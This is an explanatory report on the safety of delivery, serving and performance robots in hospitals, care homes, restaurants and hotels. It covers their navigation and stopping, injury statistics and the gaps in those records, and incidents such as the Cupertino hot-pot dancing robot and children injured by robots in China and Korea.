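# Delivery and service robots in hospitals, elder care and hospitality: safety incidents and human oversight

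## What the robots do and how they can cause harm

Service robots do useful work for people outside factory production. In hospitals they carry medicines, blood samples, meals and linen. In care homes they help staff and keep residents company, and in restaurants and hotels they bring food to tables or entertain guests. Makers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots worldwide in 2025, 24% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). Transport and logistics robots accounted for 117,500 of them, and hospitality robots came second. The transport category covers all kinds of material movement, so hospital robots are only part of it.

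A delivery robot carries goods from one place in a building to another. The best-known hospital model is the TUG, a motorised cart from the American company Aethon. AAMC's *Robots make the rounds* reports that, by Aethon's own count, hundreds of TUGs work in more than 150 hospitals. Other service robots do different jobs. Paro, a robotic baby seal, responds to stroking and soothes people with dementia. Ultraviolet robots disinfect empty rooms, and at Henry Ford Hospital a sensor outside the door shuts the machine down if someone starts to enter. Delivery robots, by contrast, share corridors with whoever happens to be there.

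### A blood sample's journey

In *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments*, Valner, Masnavi and colleagues (2022) described in unusual detail how a robot took blood samples from an intensive care unit to the laboratory on one delivery at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia. The robot was a TIAGo, a wheeled model from the Spanish firm PAL Robotics, to which the team had added a bin, a touchscreen and a second computer.

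A staff member requested the trip by pressing a button on the touchscreen. The request went to the fleet server, the computer that assigns tasks to a group of robots and communicates with them. The server sent the robot its first destination only after the worker pressed the screen again to confirm that the samples were in the bin. Between the unit and the corridor were two doors, one opened by a key card and the other by a wave of the hand. A computer could not control either door directly, so the team built small motorised devices to swipe a card past one sensor and move a sheet of plastic in front of the other. Beyond the doors, the robot kept to the right of a narrow, busy corridor and steered round people and objects. Laboratory staff came out to take the samples from the bin and pressed the button again, and the robot drove back to the unit to wait. The team demonstrated that the job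 is feasible but did not report a failure rate.

The Tartu route involved no lift ride, and the team advised keeping robots away from lifts as far as possible because hospital traffic there is heavy and urgent. Larger buildings leave no choice. A TUG signals the lift's controller to request a car. UNC Hospitals' *The TUG robots are coming* (2018), a notice to staff in North Carolina before the fleet grew from 2 robots to 18, tells them to let the robot ride alone, since it has to manoeuvre inside the car, and to let it out before they step in. Two specimen robots at a hospital in Zhejiang, China, make more than a hundred trips a day between wards and laboratory, using lifts and card-operated doors unaided, as 吕 (2026), in *单台年跑2700公里、自己乘梯刷门禁 这对“医院劳模”杭州造*, reported, largely from the vendor's account. (The vendor is the company that makes or leases the robot.)

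People usually carry deliveries the last few metres to the patient. At the American hospital group Mercy, TUG delivery robots do not enter patient rooms, according to its *TUG Autonomous Mobile Robots*. At Scripps Memorial Hospital La Jolla, Scripps says, staff meet the meal robots in the lift lobby and take the trays to patients. So a patient is most likely to meet a delivery robot in a corridor or a lift.

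Someone should wipe down the robot's bin and screen before each new load, because tubes can leak and many people press the same button. The thirteen-step Tartu procedure does not include cleaning. The bin was also open, and the team considered a closed container essential for any use beyond testing.

Heller (2012), in *Danish hospital first in Europe with TUG logistics robot*, had already reported a TUG on the same kind of errand, from an emergency department to a laboratory. A February 2026 review, *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics*, still found the published evidence on such robots in clinical laboratories sparse, with much of it from pilots or case studies led by vendors.

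### Finding the way and stopping

Two types of robot do most of this work. An automated guided vehicle (AGV) follows fixed routes and normally stops at an obstacle until someone clears it. An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) locates itself on a map and plans its own way around obstacles. *Autonomous Mobile Robots in Hospital Logistics* (Fragapane, Hvolby and colleagues, 2020) attributes this difference to routing, which a central unit does for all AGVs and each AMR does for itself, using its own sensors to compute a collision-free path. The paper gives typical figures of 1–2 km/h and up to 500 kg for AGVs, and 3–4 km/h and up to 100 kg for AMRs.

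Newer machines exceed those figures. The Zhisaila C2 robots that deliver infusion bags at a hospital in Qingdao, China, travel at 2.0 m/s (7.2 km/h) with up to 300 kg on a rack, according to Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services*. They also blur the distinction between autonomous and fixed-route robots, since they navigate autonomously but along preprogrammed routes.

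To map a building for an AMR, someone drives the robot, or a special mapping robot, through it while sensors record the walls. Valner and colleagues found that small position errors added up and skewed maps of large areas, and that false obstacles could appear in the middle of a corridor, so they recommended mapping in sections and checking the result by eye. As the robot moves, it locates itself by matching its sensor readings against the map. Its software determines how it responds to things that aren't on the map. An executive at Mercy said in HEC Media's *High-Tech TUG Robots at Mercy Hospital St. Louis Help Nurses* that a TUG stops for a person and waits in case they move round it, but drives round a stationary object, which leaves unclear how it responds to a patient who is standing still to catch their breath.

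Separate devices handle safety. The terms used here come from ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the international safety standard for driverless trucks. A "virtual bumper" is a non-contact sensor, typically a laser scanner, with one or more detection zones. When something enters a zone, the robot slows, changes course or stops. An ordinary bumper is a pressure-sensitive strip that triggers a stop only after the robot has touched a person or object. A stop triggered by either device is called a protective stop, and the robot may restart by itself once the way is clear. The emergency stop is a hand-operated control that halts the robot at once, whatever its software is doing.

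Many laser scanners sweep a single horizontal plane near the floor and miss a tabletop or an outstretched arm above it. Cameras fill such gaps, but they are often installed for navigation and have no safety rating, meaning that nobody has certified how rarely they will fail. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes tests of a park-cleaning robot whose camera faced a standing child, a squatting child, a hiking pole and the leg of a charcoal grill. It detected most of them but missed the grill leg. A hospital drip stand is also a thin pole. Because the robot had no safety-rated camera, the testers counted its avoidance of such objects as an ordinary function rather than a certified safeguard.

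The red button has a drawback too, because it leaves a heavy machine standing where it stopped. In its notice, UNC Hospitals therefore tells staff to press the button in an emergency and then push the robot aside, but never into a stairwell or closet. Valner and colleagues saw a trade-off, because a robot with more equipment can do more but is harder to push out of the way.

### Speed, energy and stopping distance

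Speed decides how much all these devices can achieve, and school physics is enough to show why. A moving robot has kinetic energy E = ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. Its stopping distance is d = vt + v²/(2a), where t is the delay between detection and braking and a is the deceleration. Take a 136 kg robot with a delay of 0.3 s and braking of 1 m/s²:

| Speed | Kinetic energy | Travel before braking | Braking distance | Stopping distance |
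|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | 44 J | 0.24 m | 0.32 m | 0.56 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 272 J | 0.60 m | 2.00 m | 2.60 m |

These inputs are illustrative and don't describe a particular model, although 0.8 m/s is close to the bottom of Fragapane and colleagues' range for AMRs and 2.0 m/s is the speed Xu and colleagues gave for the Qingdao robots. The faster robot has two and a half times the speed of the slower one, more than six times the energy and more than four and a half times the stopping distance. If a patient steps out of a doorway one metre ahead, the slower robot stops with 44 cm to spare, while the faster one is still moving at about 1.8 m/s when it hits the patient. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the faster robot's stopping distance grows to 4.6 m.

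The detection zone has to be at least as long as the stopping distance. At 2.0 m/s, the robot needs more than two and a half metres of clear floor ahead, which a busy ward corridor seldom has. A robot with properly set zones will therefore spend much of its day slowing and waiting, which causes some of the delay that staff complain about. Shorter zones would keep it moving, but it would stop later.

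Energy is only a rough guide to injury. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a mobility device into crash dummies at 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 m/s. They tested a 60 kg version and a 133 kg version with a dummy passenger aboard. At 3.1 m/s, a child dummy had a 51% risk of serious chest injury from the heavier version and 32% from the lighter one; they found no significant risk of such injury at the two lower speeds. The estimated chance of fracturing an adult's shin was 7.7% at 1.0 m/s, 14.9% at 1.5 m/s and 33.2% at 3.1 m/s. Their computer model suggested that above about 20 kg extra mass makes little difference to a child's head injury, and that limiting speed near vulnerable people is the most effective precaution, followed by soft covering materials. The relevant speed is the closing speed, which includes the child's own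 speed when a child walks into a slow robot.

The falls are the more troubling result for hospitals and care homes. Hitting the ground would probably have caused a serious head injury in one of three adult trials and in 7 of 14 with the child dummy, and a slower collision did not reliably prevent it. Dummies cannot take a step to recover their balance, so the tests do not show how often a nudge from a robot would knock a real person down. A frail adult might fall where a healthy one would often stay upright.

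### Other routes to harm

Even a slow robot can trap a person. If it turns inside a lift or backs towards a wall, its motors can keep pushing and pin someone who may have no room to move away. ISO calls the space that lets a person get away from a hazard an "escape route", and an occupied lift has very little of it. This is a good reason for UNC Hospitals' rule against sharing a lift with a TUG, but visitors will not have read the notice.

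A stationary robot can trip people, and its scanner and brakes cannot prevent this. The risk depends on where the robot parks, how visible it is and whether someone has left a chair in its designated waiting place, forcing it to stop elsewhere.

A robot carrying hot food can cause harm by braking. When it slows at 1 m/s², the surface of a bowl of soup tilts by about six degrees, and at 3 m/s² by about seventeen, not counting any sloshing. Braking harder to protect a person in front may therefore spill the soup and scald someone alongside.

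A robot can also harm a patient without being near them. Fragapane and colleagues described a hospital where an AMR carries personalised cancer drugs that have a short shelf life and can cost several thousand euros. They noted that missing medicines or instruments can postpone treatment or damage a patient's health. At a hospital in Qingdao, each robot compartment opens only for staff of the ward it is meant for, and people take over the deliveries if a robot or lift fails. Xu and colleagues reported that delivery errors fell by nearly four-fifths after the hospital introduced the robots, but it overhauled its labelling and packing checks at the same time, so it is unknown how much of the drop was due to the robots. The paper also gives two different error rates for the period after the change, 0.0073% in the abstract and 0.073% in the results table. At roughly 3,500 bags a day, the lower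 rate means one error every four days and the higher rate means two or three every day.

Robots that block corridors and lifts delay beds, staff and sometimes an evacuation. Valner and colleagues wanted their robot to wait somewhere safe until a crowded corridor cleared, but their fleet software had no function for this. According to a UNC Hospitals notice, TUG delivery robots count as carts under the fire code, so someone has to move them out of corridors and exits when the alarm sounds.

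Finally, an intruder on a robot system's network could stop deliveries, send a robot somewhere it should not be or unlock a ward. A robot that opens doors and calls lifts needs authority over both, and so does its fleet server. The Tartu software included a browser page for opening and closing doors, and the team acknowledged that their door device exposed the key card and that its only cyber protection was a private network.

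### Who is in the corridor

Warehouses protect people partly by restricting who may enter. Under the ISO standard, authorised persons have training in the specific hazards, while a public zone is open to anyone "without specific training, instruction or awareness". Most hospital corridors and every restaurant floor fit the description of a public zone. The standard does not cover the additional hazards of trucks intended for public zones, for which it refers to a separate standard, or the additional hazards of work under specific hygienic requirements.

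Patients differ from warehouse workers in ways that weaken each safeguard. A patient on a drip has a thin wheeled pole and a trailing tube beside them, and a robot that misses the patient can still catch the tube. Someone leaning on a walking frame cannot step aside quickly, and a bump would knock away their support. People with poor sight have trouble noticing a low, silent machine, and a person with dementia may hear a TUG's recorded "Please step aside" without connecting it to the cart in front of them. Children may run towards the robot. Age also increases the risk of a fracture. Paez-Granados and Billard put the risk of a shin fracture in people over 70 at 1.68 times the baseline for men and 1.89 times for women.

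Software could take some of this into account. *Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot* (Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues, 2017) describes a research system trained on more than 17,000 images to tell ordinary pedestrians from people with crutches, walking frames or wheelchairs, so that a robot could be more cautious around some of them. The system addressed only impairments that a camera can detect, and people with dementia or poor sight usually have no equipment that would reveal their condition.

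### Injury, disruption and near miss

An incident is an event in which a robot injured someone, damaged property or disrupted work or care. Disruption means delay, obstruction or extra work without physical injury. A near miss could have caused injury but did not. The same stop in a corridor can be a near miss, a disruption or an injury, depending on what follows. If the robot stops just short of a patient, that is a near miss. If it then stays there and porters have to take a bed the long way round, it has caused a disruption. If the patient steps back in alarm and breaks a hip, it has caused an injury, even though it never touched the patient and the accident form may record only a "fall".

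Different sources cover different harms and risks. Injury registers and compensation claims include harm that someone reported, while newspapers, police records and court records cover events that were public or led to a dispute. Researchers who watch robots at work see the blocked lifts and extra errands. Trials in care homes record harm among a few residents over a limited time, and security audits find weaknesses that attackers may not yet have exploited.

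## What injury registers and compensation claims show

In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) identified 1,076 claims from workers injured by a robot or while working with one. Only 12 came from healthcare and social assistance, though this is the largest set of robot injury claims anyone has analysed. Most of the team works for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's workplace safety research agency.

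### Twelve healthcare claims in Ohio

The data came from the state insurer, the Ohio Bureau of Workers' Compensation, which covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. Each claim includes a description of the accident in one to three sentences. The team searched these descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot", "AGV", "AMR" and "driverless", along with a few misspellings, and found 2,399 possible matches. Three reviewers read every one and rated it on a five-point scale, from definitely robot-related to definitely not. The team included a claim without discussion if all three chose one of the top two ratings, and the reviewers discussed the uncertain ones until they agreed. They kept fewer than half of the possible matches.

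Manufacturing accounted for most of the claims (808), and 937 claims involved a robot fixed in place. Only 64 involved a mobile robot, and in another 75 the reviewers couldn't tell. Not all of the 64 seem to have involved self-driving vehicles. The reviewers classed just 34 claims of any kind as involving an autonomous or automatic robot, so for at least 30 of the mobile-robot claims they either chose a different class or could not decide. In one accident the paper describes, a worker reached under an AGV for a safety switch and a wheel ran over his hand.

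The 12 healthcare claims cost $290,102 in total, an average of $24,175 per claim, compared with $7,718 for the whole set. The published table does not show what kind of robot was involved in any of the 12. They could have involved delivery robots, surgical robots, pharmacy arms or exoskeletons (powered frames that a worker wears). It is therefore impossible to tell from these figures whether delivery robots injured any healthcare workers in Ohio in those 20 years.

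The healthcare average is also unreliable because it is based on only twelve claims. Lost-time claims (those with at least eight days off work) cost $47,526 on average across the study, so six at that price would account for nearly the whole healthcare total. In construction, which had only 15 claims, five falls made up 99% of the cost and raised the mean to $85,821. The median is a better guide because one or two expensive cases barely change it. The healthcare median was $4,419, more than eight times the overall median of $532, so a single catastrophic case does not explain the gap. Healthcare workers may have suffered worse injuries, or they may have been less likely to claim for small ones.

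Claims from restaurants and hotels are even harder to find. NIOSH puts these businesses in its services sector, which had 158 claims, but 114 of those came from temporary employment agencies, and 98 of the agency workers were working in manufacturing. All other service businesses in the state had 44 claims in total over two decades. Service-sector claims rose from 6 in 2001 to 8 in 2020. Suresh and colleagues said the rise "warrants closer attention", although they found it was not statistically significant (p = 0.505). The data end in 2020, so they don't cover the rapid recent growth in robot sales.

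### Severe injuries and deaths

American employers must report a worker's injury to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) if it leads to inpatient hospital treatment, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot-related accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 accidents, caused by mobile robots, resulted in 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

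This pattern fits the machines' shape, since a low vehicle hits people below the knee. A robotic drive unit struck a warehouse worker in Colorado in August 2024, according to a later OSHA report that the website RecallCheck reproduces as *Amazon Fulfillment Center*. The worker had a fractured ankle and needed surgery. The crash tests described earlier also pointed to shin fractures.

Sanders and colleagues sorted the accident descriptions by "tasks, precipitating mechanisms, and contributing factors". They concluded that robots need guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs and fingers, and that OSHA needs more structured and detailed accident descriptions. Their published summary refers to industrial robots and does not break the accidents down by workplace, so it does not show whether any happened in a hospital, care home, restaurant or hotel.

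OSHA's own records for the same years include at least one possible case. On 29 December 2020, a worker at a Florida hospital hurt their lower back while "pushing a robotic cart" and was hospitalized, according to RecallCheck's *AdventHealth Ocala*. The one-sentence description fits either a stopped delivery robot or a surgical robot, which also stands on a wheeled base that staff push. The coder recorded the source of the injury as medical and surgical equipment, which may point to a surgical robot.

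RecallCheck's copy shows no inspection number, so OSHA probably never sent an inspector. OSHA's investigations form a separate, smaller collection. The 20 most recent entries under the keyword "Robot" in its *Accident Search Results* run from January 2019 to February 2024, and none has the industry code of a hospital, care home, hotel or restaurant. One concerns an employment agency, whose worker could have been working almost anywhere. The keyword also doesn't prove that a robot caused the incident, since one of the nine deaths on the list is titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes".

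Data on deaths cover a longer period. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a federal census of fatal work injuries and found 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots accounted for 34 and mobile robots for 7. Thirty-two of the people who died worked in manufacturing. The industries of the other nine are unknown because confidentiality rules prevented Layne from publishing details of very small groups. All 41 deaths occurred in private businesses, so none occurred in publicly owned hospitals, though some could have occurred in private ones.

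At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In a separate case that Layne cites, a worker was trying to remove debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed them. A hospital cart has far less force than a forklift, but a similar accident could happen in a corridor if a robot stops for an obstruction, someone bends down to remove it, and the robot starts moving again because the path is clear.

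### When the robot is just a cart

All of these studies searched records for keywords, so they depended on someone having written the right word. The injury codes Layne used and the codes for causes of death at work belonged to the same system, which had no separate category for robots. Washington State's investigators have also had to search for keywords, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*.

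Hospital staff don't always use the words that these studies searched for. The Ohio search terms did not include "cart" or "TUG", so a claim that read "TUG ran over foot in hallway" would not have reached the three reviewers. Layne's list left out "AMR", which Layne acknowledged might have found more cases. Adding brand names to that list would not have helped, because the census removes them from its descriptions.

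Searching for every cart would return a large number of ordinary ones. In RecallCheck's *Elliot Health System*, a hospital worker in New Hampshire stepped aside in a hallway in November 2022 to let someone pass, and a linen cart struck them. The worker had a herniated disc. The coder classified the cart as unpowered, and nothing in the report suggests a robot, but the description also leaves out who or what was moving the cart. A report of a delivery-robot accident would read much the same if the witness saw nothing unusual about the machine.

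The word "auto" causes the opposite problem. RecallCheck's *Southcoast Health* reports that a hospital worker in Massachusetts broke an ankle in October 2022 when an "auto-scrubber" pinned her against a door frame and ran over her foot. The machine was probably a powered scrubber that a person walks behind, rather than the cleaning robot its name suggests, because she had been holding it until it ran over her foot.

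Records from 2023 onward may be somewhat better because the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced a new version of its coding system with that year's data. It includes a code for "Autonomous or robotic system failure" as a contributing factor, which should help when a sensor or brake fails. It is less clear that a coder would use it when the robot worked as intended, for example if it parked in a doorway and a nurse fell over it. The new version also has a group for wheeled containers and material-moving equipment, where a coder could easily place a delivery robot that the accident form calls a cart.

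### People and injuries outside the registers

These sources cover only people at work, so their figures leave out injuries to patients, care-home residents, visitors and diners. If a robot knocked over a nurse and a patient, only the nurse could file a workers' compensation claim. This is a serious gap for hospitals and care homes, where the people most likely to break a bone in a fall are often not employees.

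The Ohio data also exclude most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. Large hospital groups, which can afford fleets of robots, may therefore be missing. Some employees don't file claims because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system.

OSHA's public file of severe injuries covers only about half of American workers, according to OSHA's *2022 & 2023 Summary of Severe Injury Reports*. It mostly leaves out states that run their own safety programmes, including California. UCSF Health in San Francisco had the TUG fleet that travelled farthest in 2022–2023, by the vendor's count, but a severe injury to one of its porters would not normally appear in the file. Employers also underreport, and OSHA warns that the data are not statistically representative.

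The OSHA file leaves out small injuries, such as a bruised shin, a sprained wrist, or a broken toe that a doctor treats without admitting the patient. Compensation claims include less serious injuries. In Ohio, 85% of the robot claims involved no more than seven days off work, and some cost the insurer nothing. Employers' own injury logs, which also cover only workers, are another possible source. OSHA says they describe cases less serious than a hospital stay, including injuries that only led to a change of duties.

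Injuries to patients might appear in medical device reports or a hospital's safety reports. The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of harm from medical devices in a database called MAUDE, but a cart that carries linen would not normally count as a medical device because it neither diagnoses nor treats anyone. England, Japan and South Korea have national systems for reporting patient safety incidents, but these may record a patient's trip over a robot as a fall. Britain's scheme for reporting workplace accidents, known as RIDDOR, is more promising because it includes some injuries to members of the public. The EU's statistics on accidents at work have the same limitation as the American ones.

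The searches described here found no delivery-robot entries in Ohio's claims, OSHA's severe injury reports and accident investigations, or the American census of deaths at work. This is little evidence of safety, and none of the searches covered patient safety or medical device reports. Suresh and colleagues cite earlier research on robot accidents from Germany, Japan, Sweden, South Korea and Finland, but it reveals little about hospitals or restaurants. The South Korean study, for example, concerned deaths in manufacturing.

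### One injury, many possible rates

Even a complete list of injuries would not show how dangerous the robots are. OSHA received 1,190 reports of severe forklift injuries in 2022 and 2023, while Sanders and colleagues found 23 accidents with mobile robots in eight years. That is well over a hundred times as many forklift cases a year, but forklifts are also far more common. None of these sources gives the number of either machine in use, so the comparison cannot show which is safer.

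The Ohio figures have the same problem. Even on the generous assumption that all 12 healthcare claims involved delivery robots, the injury rate depends on how many of these robots were in use. If the state's hospitals and care homes had an average of 50 over the 20 years, the rate would be 12 injuries in 1,000 robot-years, or one a year for every 83 robots. If they had an average of 500, it would be one a year for every 833. Both fleet sizes are invented, and the registers contain no information about which is more realistic.

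Vendors do have figures on use. Aethon's *We are robo-makers*, a promotional page about the company's busiest customers of 2022–2023, lists the number of deliveries for several hospital fleets. The table uses Aethon's figures to show what the injury rate would be in a hypothetical case where each fleet had injured exactly one person.

| Fleet | Deliveries | Injuries per million deliveries |
|---|---|---|
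| University Health, all deliveries | 185,527 | 5.4 |
| Royal Melbourne Hospital, surgical | 48,938 | 20 |
| St. Elizabeth Healthcare, pharmacy | 24,185 | 41 |
| Advent Health, laboratory | 5,000 | 200 |

A single injury gives a rate 37 times as high at the bottom of the table as at the top. With so few events, chance alone could also reverse the order the next year.

Which fleet looks safer can also depend on whether injuries are counted per delivery or per mile. One fleet might make 100,000 deliveries of a tenth of a mile each, and another 20,000 deliveries of a mile each. If each fleet injures one person, the second has five times the injury rate per delivery (50 per million against 10) but half the rate per mile (50 per million against 100). Neither unit accounts for how many people the robots pass. A robot might have dozens of close encounters in a mile through a busy ward and almost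 none in a mile through a service tunnel at night.

Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and Suresh and colleagues suggested that safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but they could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all employers. A fall in the number of factory workers would also reduce claims, and the pandemic disrupted work in the final year. Three-quarters of the claims came from manufacturing, so the trend is weak evidence about robots in hospitals.

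A hospital could calculate a useful rate of staff injuries per robot delivery, because the vendor counts the deliveries and the employer keeps the injury log. To include patients, the hospital would also need to record on its accident forms whether a robot was present, even if it touched nobody.

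## News, police and court records from restaurants and hotels

Restaurant diners and hotel guests cannot file workers' compensation claims, so when a robot hurts or alarms one of them, the evidence is usually a phone video, a newspaper article, a police report or, occasionally, a court judgment. These records often describe an event in far more detail than a claim does, but they exist only if somebody filmed the event or complained about it. A dancing robot at a California hot-pot restaurant went viral in 2026, although it apparently injured nobody.

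### The dancing robot in Cupertino

In March 2026, a video spread of a humanoid robot dancing wildly at the Cupertino branch of Haidilao, a Chinese hot-pot chain. The American Bazaar reported that the video had been posted on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu and that the robot appeared to be an AgiBot X2. The robot's job is to greet and entertain customers, not to carry food. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes it waving its arms and kicking its legs. It pounded on a table, sending chopsticks, tableware and condiments flying. According to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*, it continued for another minute with sauce on its hand.

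*Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) describes how staff tried to stop the robot. One employee grabbed it from behind while trying to open its control app. Two colleagues joined in, and all three repeatedly ducked to avoid its hands. They eventually held it by a strap on its neck and pulled it away from the tables. None of these accounts mentions anyone pressing an emergency stop.

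An employee told The Mercury News, a local newspaper, that the only consequence was a few spilled sauces. Hoodline's *San Jose Hot Pot Chaos as Dancing Robot Loses It* (2026) describes "no obvious injuries" in the clip, and Particle.news' *Haidilao Reinstates Dancing Robot After Viral Cupertino Incident* adds that Haidilao reported none. These sources would not include minor injuries that diners noticed later, such as bruises, but the event can reasonably be treated as a disruption with minor spills. It was also a near miss if hot broth was within reach of the robot's arms, since a bowl of it could have caused severe burns, as ThePrint noted.

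The reports disagree on basic facts. Hoodline placed the event in San Jose on "Tuesday" and described staff wrestling the robot to the floor. Ngo placed it in Cupertino a few weeks before 18 March. That Tuesday was 17 March, when the clip appeared in a post on X, so Hoodline may have mistaken the day the video spread for the day of the event.

### The wrong dance or the wrong place

The employee blamed human error, saying someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space", according to a Mercury News interview quoted in The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos*. By this account, the robot had been doing its normal greeting and dance until someone accidentally started a more vigorous mode.

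Haidilao said in a statement to NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or ..." and that all its actions were preprogrammed. It said staff had brought the robot closer to a table at a guest's request, "which is not its typical operating setting", and the lack of space had affected its movement. The statement, which eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026) reproduces in part, does not mention a wrong button.

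Both accounts could be true, since someone may have moved the robot to please a guest and then pressed the wrong button. Under either account the robot was not at fault, but both come from parties with an interest in the matter. The robot's log might show which routine started and when, but none of the reports cites one. None suggests hacking either, though security researchers have shown that it is possible with some restaurant robots.

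The two explanations call for different precautions. If the robot performed the wrong dance, the app needs a mode lock, such as a passcode for the vigorous routine, or the restaurant could remove that routine. If the robot danced in the wrong place, staff need to keep it within a fixed area, even if a guest asks them to move it. A preprogrammed dance repeats the same movements even when a table is in the way, unless the software checks the surroundings first.

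The size of that area depends on the dance. If the robot's arms reach 0.6 m from the centre of its body and a gentle routine moves its feet up to 0.5 m in any direction, it can hit anything within 1.1 m of its starting point. Allowing another half metre for a diner who pushes back a chair, the restaurant should keep clear a circle 3.2 m across. If a vigorous routine moves the feet a full metre, the circle grows to 4.2 m. (These measurements are illustrative and do not describe the AgiBot.) Because someone can press the wrong button, the restaurant should clear enough space for the most vigorous routine that staff can start.

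Haidilao seems to have addressed both the robot's position and its speed. The robot went back to work near the entrance, away from the tables, and ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) reports that it now dances more slowly.

Neither explanation accounts for the minute after the robot hit the table. Joanna Stern, NBC's technology analyst, said that the robot had to have a kill switch, which the staff couldn't use at the time. The American Bazaar wrote only that there might be one. A phone app is a worse way to stop a robot than a button on its body, because the worker has to unlock the phone, find the app and rely on the connection, all with one hand while the other restrains the robot. But a two-legged robot may fall when a button cuts power to its motors, and in a hot-pot restaurant it could land on a table of boiling broth. One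 person should therefore hold the robot while another stops it. The Cupertino staff did hold the robot, but they were improvising.

### Robot shows that injured children

Similar performances at a shopping centre and a science museum in China have caused injuries. The machines and the problems are much the same as those in restaurants.

In March 2026, four humanoid robots were performing on a stage at a mall in Linyi, Shandong province. Staff had put up a cordon and repeatedly told people to keep away, but children climbed over it to touch the robots, and one robot's leg hit a boy during a martial arts routine. The rental company paid his medical costs in full. 刘晓程, who works in robot rental, told 法治日报 for its article *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定* (2026) that the robot could not break off its performance in time once it had received the command. His remark is more worrying than anything in the Cupertino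 reports because it suggests that even a trained operator who is ready at the controls may be too late.

A worse injury occurred in Xiangyang, Hubei province, on 12 November 2025, when a robot at the city's science museum kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten visit. She lost four baby teeth, two of them later during treatment, and needed stitches, according to 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance during a rehearsal. The girl's mother said there had been no barrier, no warning line and nobody assigned to watch the children. She also said none of the organisations involved had given the family the robot's log or the operator's training records.

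Operators may have had very little training. In *机器人表演伤人，谁该负责？* (胡, 2026), a former rental worker said that a quick learner can pick up the controls in an hour or two and that the job requires no licence. An engineer in the same article said that many shows do not reduce the robots' force or range of movement, because that would spoil the effect. The engineer added that emergency stops may be awkwardly placed or unfamiliar to the people who need them.

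At a technology fair in Shenzhen in 2016, an exhibitor's employee pressed forward instead of reverse and drove a robot into a glass panel, which shattered and cut a visitor's ankle. The manufacturer blamed the employee for this mistake and for failing to stop the robot in time. It also said that the robot's face cover had been open, which switched off its obstacle sensors. *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (方, 2026) describes both this case and one in Wuhan in June 2026, in which a robot dog hit a two-year-old girl on the forehead. Her family said that another child had been controlling it.

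### Serving robots, running children and hot soup

Most restaurant robots are serving robots, wheeled stacks of open trays that drive themselves from the kitchen to the table. Dancing humanoids are still rare. The best-documented injury caused by a serving robot was the subject of a court case in Chaozhou, in southern China.

In March 2024, a serving robot in a restaurant knocked down a child under four who was running about, splitting the skin over the child's left eyebrow. The restaurant paid part of the medical bill and waived the cost of the meal, but it and the family could not agree on compensation. The family sued for a little over 10,000 yuan, arguing that the restaurant had no safety signs and too little protection. The restaurant replied that employees had repeatedly asked the mother to look after the child. The court found that the restaurant had not proved it had done enough to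 keep its customers safe, and that the child's guardian had also been careless. It ordered the restaurant to bear half of the loss.

As 方 reports it, the judgment concerns the people in the room and doesn't establish whether the robot detected the child, how fast it was going or whether it braked. These details matter because a child can also run into a robot that has already stopped. 郑飞, a law professor quoted in the article, said that companies hold the operating logs and core technical data, which makes it hard for an injured person to prove what caused an accident.

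In a Korean case from November 2026, a child standing in a restaurant aisle looked back as a serving robot approached with galbitang, a beef-rib soup. The child turned round again to walk on and collided with the robot, and hot soup fell on the child's arm. It caused a second-degree burn, for which the hospital expects a year of outpatient treatment. The child's parent gave this account to the television programme 사건반장, and *서빙로봇과 '쾅' 부딪친 아이, 화상 입어…"형사 고소 진행중* (김, 2026) summarised it on 27 November. By then the parent was negotiating with the restaurant's insurer and pursuing a criminal complaint. No finding has been published yet, and the summary does not include the restaurant's side.

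The parent thought that covering the soup or placing it lower would have prevented the burn. A lower shelf would shorten the fall but also bring the bowl closer to a toddler's face, so a rigid cover seems better, though restaurants may not like it. For *多様化した食品提供における食品防御上の課題に関する検討*, a study funded by the Japanese government, 加藤, 多川 and colleagues interviewed two large dealers in serving robots about food tampering. One had fitted a curtain-like cover at a restaurant's request but later removed it because it was inconvenient. Both dealers mainly sell the BellaBot, a cat-faced model from the Chinese firm Pudu. It speaks when touched, and customers are supposed to touch it, which is a strange thing to encourage with a machine that carries hot food past children.

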